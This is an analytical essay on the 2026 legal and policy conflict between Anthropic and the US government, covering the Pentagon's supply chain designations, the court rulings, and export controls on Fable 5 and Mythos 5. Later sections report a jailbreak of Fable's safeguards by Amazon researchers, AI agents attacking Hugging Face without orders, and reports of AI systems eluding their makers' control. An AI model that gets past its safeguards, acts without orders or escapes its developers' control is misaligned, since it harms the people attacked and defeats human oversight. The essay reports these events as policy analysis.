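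Even a question that ends this harmlessly causes a problem, because a commander needs to know beforehand what the equipment will do and whether using it will start a dispute. Clearer contract language would reduce that uncertainty without removing the limits. The military also kept relying on Claude, which supported American operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker (2026) cites. The two limits evidently allowed a good deal of wartime use.

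Even under a contract for all lawful uses, the captain could lose a system because the supplier declined to renew, withdrew an old model or went bankrupt. Michael told CNBC in May that it was irresponsible to rely on a single AI partner, as reported by Jain (2026) in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. In his memorandum, Hegseth likewise asks for systems whose components the military can replace at commercial speed. Using several suppliers and replaceable components deals with nearly all of the risk that Thayer describes, including the risk from suppliers who accept the Pentagon's terms, and makes any one company's refusal much less important.

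### How Claude left the Pentagon's systems

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. They missed the deadline. On September 10 Michael said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to Constantin. Work by the software company Palantir on Maven, a military AI system, had moved months earlier. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

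The ban restricted contractors less than Hegseth first announced, when he forbade them any commercial activity with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers in the California case said the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could still forbid this by other means.

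Michael described the problem more broadly in his CNBC interview of November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. "You can't use it for weapons development," he said of Claude, adding that the terms also ruled out battlefield management. He reasoned that a product weapons makers could not use was a risk to a supply chain made up of weapons makers.

These restrictions are much wider than the two that the talks failed over. The Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to give up most of the others. Michael may have meant the company's earlier terms, or the commercial terms under which some contractors buy Claude. If he meant Anthropic's final position, his description does not match the court's findings.

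CNBC also asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for supply chain activities or the things that Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker. His answer was narrower than the spokesperson's October statement, and it does not rule out defensive work on software flaws. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model for its own work. If it was still doing so in the autumn, the department had not stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

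## Whether the government may penalise a company for its safety position

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic and buy another company's model. Anthropic sued over what the government did besides changing suppliers.

### The three acts and the two statutes

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase out the technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. Agencies with no defense role complied too. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, according to Judge Rita Lin's August order for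 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In a directive the same afternoon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred every private company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a caterer at a naval base could not use Claude to do its accounts.

On March 3 Hegseth signed the two supply chain risk designations. Congress passed the older statute, § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks, as Lawfare recounts. The newer one, § 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under both, the head of the agency must determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ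 in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the Pentagon can exclude the supplier from | Work on national security systems | Pentagon contracts, and subcontracts for Pentagon work |
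| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | The statute requires it, except in urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. It challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else before Lin in San Francisco.

### The provisional rulings of March and April

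On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked all three measures before her: Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation. The administration then withdrew the labels and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The administration also appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

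Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation, but the court refused on April 8. The judges accepted that the company would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm", as PBS reported, and wrote that its petition raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD. The refusal left open whether the designation was lawful, but it meant that contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, despite Anthropic's win in California.

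### Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. A company that claims the government retaliated against its speech must show that the speech was protected, that the government's response was harsh enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it does, the government must prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

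The government argued that the case involved only a contract, not speech. Lin replied that people can discuss matters of great public importance during a negotiation, and that Anthropic was arguing about the limits on the government's use of frontier AI. The government did not dispute that its measures were harsh enough. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it.

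Lin relied largely on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He and Trump both wrote that the company had tried to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private negotiations had been polite, Lin took the phrase to mean public pressure. Officials had also announced the penalty on social media before anyone began the formal findings, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

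In his memorandum of March 2, Emil Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which was further evidence of retaliation. He also gave other reasons for penalising the company, but citing its press statements as one of them makes retaliation much easier to prove.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause quietly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and nobody recorded doubts about its trustworthiness until the dispute reached the press. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have protected the company.

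The second reason is weak. On February 24 Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the clause, which implies that he would not if it agreed. The first reason is better, but it also has an innocent explanation. The Pentagon began requiring "all lawful uses" only in the fall of 2025, so the restrictions may have begun to matter because the department's demands changed.

Lin also pointed to the breadth of the penalties. A department that objects to a contract term has reason to stop buying the product, and perhaps to keep it out of its contractors' military work. It has no obvious security reason to stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. However, Hegseth had privately threatened measures almost as broad on February 24, two days before Amodei published his refusal, so he may have wanted mainly to frighten Anthropic into signing, rather than to punish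 it for speaking, though neither motive has much to do with protecting a supply chain.

Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that these penalties went far beyond a customer's decision and would fail even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

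### The argument from trust

On March 17, Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. Once the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because a company this hostile might "poison" a future version.

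Lin answered that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public, and she saw no way to infer sabotage from that. An open refusal seems, if anything, to be evidence against a secret plan, because a supplier that meant to sabotage the military would do better to sign the clause and say nothing.

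The government's own conduct also weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael still hoped for a deal the day after the designation, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. A contract clause would be unlikely to stop a company willing to sabotage its software, so the government couldn't explain Michael's readiness to settle for a new contract by replying that a buyer may want a product and distrust its maker.

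### Due process and the word "adversary"

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give a company notice and a hearing before it takes away a legal right. Damage to reputation is enough to support a claim only when combined with the loss of such a right. Lin found that the § 3252 designation damaged Anthropic's reputation by labelling it an adversary, and that the government's measures took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

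A hearing could have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access models already in military use, an error the company could easily have corrected. Lin saw no emergency that would excuse the lack of notice, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Michael had argued that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and were therefore a supply chain risk. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, so it did not cover a company that stated its conditions openly. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

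Hegseth had also skipped safeguards. The statute requires the letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but his did not. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating against Anthropic.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It conceded that no statute authorised the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She set aside the directive and the designation and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

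### Katsas's reading of § 4713

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The statutory question was largely about the meaning of "manipulate".

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile acts. Katsas gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model, whatever its motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty"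 and not merely a risk.

The wording gives him some support, because Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in the older statute and the more neutral "any person" and "manipulate" in the newer one. But his reading covers practically all software, because designing a program means arranging what it will and won't do. An email program that blocks suspicious attachments would qualify. His reading would also leave "sabotage" and "maliciously" adding almost nothing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. If the definition rules out so little, the main limit on the power is the requirement that exclusion be necessary, which the agency head decides.

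Katsas found "ample support" for Hegseth's judgement. The D.C. Circuit's opinion relies on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, Claude's refusals of requests from government users, and the dispute over a military operation. According to RedState, Anthropic put press reports in the record that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

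The government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the court considered Anthropic's control over training and possible updates sufficient without that claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Such a failure would not require a hostile supplier, so this worry is more plausible than the fear of sabotage that Lin rejected.

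### The constitutional claims and the dissent

Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the Pentagon had taken serious action against the company, but he disagreed about the cause. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay of January 2026. Hegseth acted only when the talks failed. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post was mainly about Anthropic's refusal to grant access for every lawful purpose. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion.

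This is good evidence that general advocacy did not cause the designation, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand in February did not. Amodei refused the clause and criticised the demand in the same statement, so the timing can't show whether Hegseth was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

On due process, Katsas found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and had given it a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows an agency to give notice after acting if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth had declared such an interest. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It may have wanted to immediately stop new projects from depending on the model, but that is a weaker reason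 for acting without a hearing than an immediate danger would be.

The majority also held that any failure to follow the procedure was harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, The Vanguard USA reported. In *Hesai*, the same court had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk reports that she thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not need to address the First Amendment claim because she had decided that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

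### How both rulings can stand

Neither court has to follow the other. They interpreted different statutes, and Anthropic can meet one statute's definition but not the other's. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered the same post by Hegseth and much of the same history. But Katsas judged only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin judged a ban across the whole government and a boycott by contractors, for which a security reason is much harder to find. Lin also made the government prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, whereas Katsas found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech caused the exclusion.

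Much of Lin's ruling would stand even if a higher court preferred Katsas's view of the motive. The boycott had no basis in any statute, and the § 3252 designation would still fail under Lin's reading of the definition. The injunction against Trump's order is more vulnerable, because without the retaliation finding it would depend on due process.

Today the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. The Pentagon is not allowed to enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore use Claude to help design an airliner, but not a fighter for the air force. Civilian agencies may choose whether to buy Claude, as long as they don't reject it to carry out Trump's order.

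The head of a civilian agency could make a separate determination under § 4713. Lin's injunction protects Anthropic against further retaliation, but other labs have no such protection. The D.C. Circuit would hear their challenges and apply the definition Katsas adopted.

### The outside briefs

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one, by Joel Thayer, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers and former service secretaries, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, industry associations, and Catholic theologians. In California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief for Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. The support came from across the political spectrum, which suggests that people feared the precedent even if they did not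 particularly like Anthropic.

In California, trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products that contained work done with Claude. They feared the government could treat any of them the same way without making findings first.

In another brief, 38 people who work on AI at major companies argued that the penalties would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to recognise a catastrophic misuse of AI. They have an interest in their own freedom to speak. Their argument does not depend on Anthropic being right about Claude, because even a mistaken warning can be useful if it leads other experts to check.

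In his response to Lin's ruling, Thayer agrees that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review. His objection to a supplier's veto is a good reason to stop using Claude in military systems, but it does not justify the boycott or the ban at civilian agencies.

### When public statements count against a supplier

Lin and Katsas both treat a lab's advocacy of AI safety as protected speech and would let the Pentagon stop buying from a lab that rejects its terms. The difficult question is when the government may use a lab's public statements as evidence that the lab is a dangerous supplier.

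Such statements are fair evidence when they describe the product. If a lab announces that it has trained its model to refuse help with drone strikes, an army has good reason not to build a drone system on that model. It would have the same reason if its own testers had discovered the refusal. Katsas used some of Anthropic's statements this way. He quoted Amodei's explanation that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality" when describing how the company shapes what the model will do.

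Amodei's statement that AI can undermine democratic values in some cases showed that he disagreed with the Pentagon, not that he would tamper with its software. To use such criticism as evidence of danger, the government would need something to connect the two, such as a threat or an earlier attempt to interfere, and Lin found no such connection.

The harshest statement in the record was a message that Amodei reportedly sent to his staff on February 27. In it he dismissed safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The news site The Information published it on March 4, the day after the designation, and Lin saw no sign that the government had known of it earlier. The message shows how little Amodei trusted the Pentagon's public account, but it contains no plan to damage anything.

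Amodei's statement of February 26 is the hardest case, because it was both a refusal to sign and a public argument. One way to separate the two is to ask what the Pentagon would have done if he had sent the same refusal in a private letter. It would probably still have excluded Claude, since Hegseth had threatened to do that before the statement appeared. So Katsas was probably right about the exclusion, whether or not he read the statute correctly. The answer is less clear for the wider penalties. Hegseth had also threatened those in private, but he and Trump announced them with long complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric and politics.

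The D.C. Circuit's ruling may still discourage labs from giving warnings, even though Judge Katsas found no retaliation. The government can more easily prove manipulation against a lab that explains in public how it trains its models to refuse. A lab that wants military work therefore has a reason to describe its training vaguely. Commanders can plan around refusals they know about, but a vague description may leave them to discover one in the middle of an operation.

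### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

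A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They argued that its position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The first claim responds to the administration's argument about staying ahead of China.

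On November 18, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept, because the ruling lets an agency treat a supplier's openly stated safety restrictions as a supply chain risk. Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

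## What the government did about risks it publicly played down

In June, three months before President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, his Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. Officials who thought the labs' warnings were false would have had little reason to do this. They may believe some of the warnings and object only to letting the labs decide how to respond. The order is the best kind of test of this explanation because Anthropic was being less cautious than the government. By then, however, other officials had been trying for two months to get hold of Anthropic's most dangerous model.

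### Federal access to Mythos

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court, the White House was negotiating with the company over federal agencies' use of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. On April 17, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Dario Amodei. Trump said "I have no idea" when journalists asked him about the meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

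Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that one concern was that hackers could use Mythos or similar tools to break into the financial system. The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so banks and agencies that got the model first could repair their defences before criminals had anything like it. According to the Miami Herald, senior officials urged Wall Street leaders to use Mythos, and the government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, was preparing protections so that agencies could start using it. These officials evidently believed Anthropic's claim about what the model could do.

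Civilian agencies were free to use Claude by then, because Judge Rita Lin had blocked Trump's order in March. The Pentagon's own exclusion was still in force, yet Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The 180-day phase-out hardly explains adopting a new product. If the report is correct, some people in the department thought the model's value outweighed the risk they had attributed to its supplier.

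By the end of the month, the White House was drafting an executive action that could have wound down the dispute. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) quotes one source calling it a way to "save face and bring em back in". The designation remained in place.

### Executive Order 14409

In early May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of innovation without guardrails.

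Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. A withdrawn May draft reportedly allowed for a voluntary 90-day review, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding that cites Politico.

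The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days at most. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives as its reason that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Officials had 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The government develops a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
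2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so it takes for granted only one of the four dangers for which Amodei proposed mandatory tests in his June essay.

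Taking part is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars officials from reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". They may still look for that authority in another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The export controls of June 12

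Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong protections against misuse, and released Mythos, which had fewer protections, to a small group of cyber defenders. On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

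Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Sacks wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

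Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This reason fits the jailbreak poorly, because the letter restricted only foreigners and a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a Chinese spy. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so much of the letter's added effect fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. Lutnick may have chosen export law mainly because it was quick.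 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that a letter of this kind needs no formal approval from other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Most of the public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

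Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI was responsible for such work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's explanation, although strong safeguards can still have a significant gap.

### Whether using a model is an export

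Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the statutory power before. The legal difficulty is that someone using Fable from abroad sends it a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The analysis also describes a bill before Congress that would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked that authority in June.

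The government could reply that access to the model slowly transfers its technology through distillation, the training of a rival model on the model's answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this reply weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt the compiled form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

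Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Members of the House had already asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice procedures (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler acknowledged in July that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one.

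### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

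Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity.

Officials now backed the voluntary process created by the June 2 order with a threat. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

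In February the government punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its model. It punished the company again in June, this time for releasing a model too freely. Hegseth and Lutnick both refused to let Anthropic make the final decisions about its own product. The June controls are good evidence that officials accepted the claim about cyber risk, because they made little sense if Mythos was harmless.

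The administration's hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the controls, because Lutnick lifted them after eighteen days and the government also asked OpenAI to restrict a model. Hostility may have contributed, since the controls singled out one lab over a jailbreak that revealed only what weaker models could already do.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained that Lutnick had acted without a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

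### Commerce and the Pentagon disagree

On September 2 Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." He said the company had done what the government asked and was "back on the right side". The next day Pentagon official Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at his department and for the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

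Both statements could be legally correct, because the § 4713 designation still stood and Commerce has no say in whom the Pentagon excludes. But the statements conflict on whether Anthropic is trustworthy, which was central to the Pentagon's case in California. Lutnick trusted the company because it had complied, and he did not mention the safety of its models.

Officials also disagreed about who should respond to AI. Bessent clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One source in the article called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. These divisions make it risky to treat the administration as having a single belief about AI risk. Trump's speeches, Bessent's worry about the banks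 and the Pentagon's distrust of a supplier come from people with different jobs and information.

### The autumn measures

On September 25, eleven days after Trump's "hoax" post, the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is useful if an AI system might do something that neither government ordered or that one government might mistake for an attack. The channel leaves each country free to regulate its own labs.

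The White House Accord of September 29 followed what AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes as alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

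On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission enforces both consumer protection and competition law, and Axios described this as an inquiry into AI safety. The commission can open an inquiry without taking much of a position on risk. It might find that the labs' products are dangerous, or that the labs have misled the public about them.

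Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, met in November to discuss AI-powered cyberattacks, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, drawing on Reuters, reports that members considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael, who is vice chair of the task force, also spoke about the work on national standards for how labs should report safety incidents, but the administration announced no mandatory reporting.

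### Who tests the models

The June 2 order gave Commerce only a consulting role in the new cyber tests. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, some officials wanted the NSA to do the testing, while others argued that only CAISI, with about 30 employees, had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

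In October, CNA carried a report that three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, so the move was not simply a White House takeover.

Critics told the AP they fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to Trump. Both could happen at once. A tester whose results reach the president quickly can prevent a dangerous release, but if those results stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on them.

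### Cyber risk and loss of control

| Act | Date in 2026 | Risk claim it presupposes | Who keeps the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal access to Mythos | From April | AI can find software flaws well enough to threaten banks and agencies | Anthropic chooses who gets the model, and agencies decide whether to use it |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | Some models have dangerous cyber capabilities | The NSA director designates models, but developers choose whether to take part |
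| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12–30 | Foreign military intelligence could misuse the models | The Commerce Secretary |
| US–China channel | September 25 | An AI incident could endanger both countries | Each government |
| White House Accord | September 29 | A lab's control over its own systems can fail | The companies |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed September 30 | The labs' conduct may harm the public | The commission decides what to investigate |
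| Super Intelligence Force meeting | November | AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, sometimes without orders | Companies choose whether to report |

Until September, officials could have done all of this without believing that humans might lose control of AI. They were worried about enemies and criminals using a powerful tool, a familiar kind of threat that the government can measure by giving a model software to attack. Predictions of an AI takeover concern systems that nobody has built. Someone can reasonably accept the first danger and reject the second, so Trump's remark about robots taking over the world does not by itself make the export controls hypocritical.

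The autumn measures are harder to explain this way. No enemy was directing the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and officials who want labs to report such incidents must accept that developers sometimes lose control of their agents. They can still believe that these failures will stay small, but they need a reason to, because more capable agents could do more damage when they escape. The classified test in the June order won't give them one, because it measures what a model can do in a cyberattack, not whether it stays within its instructions.

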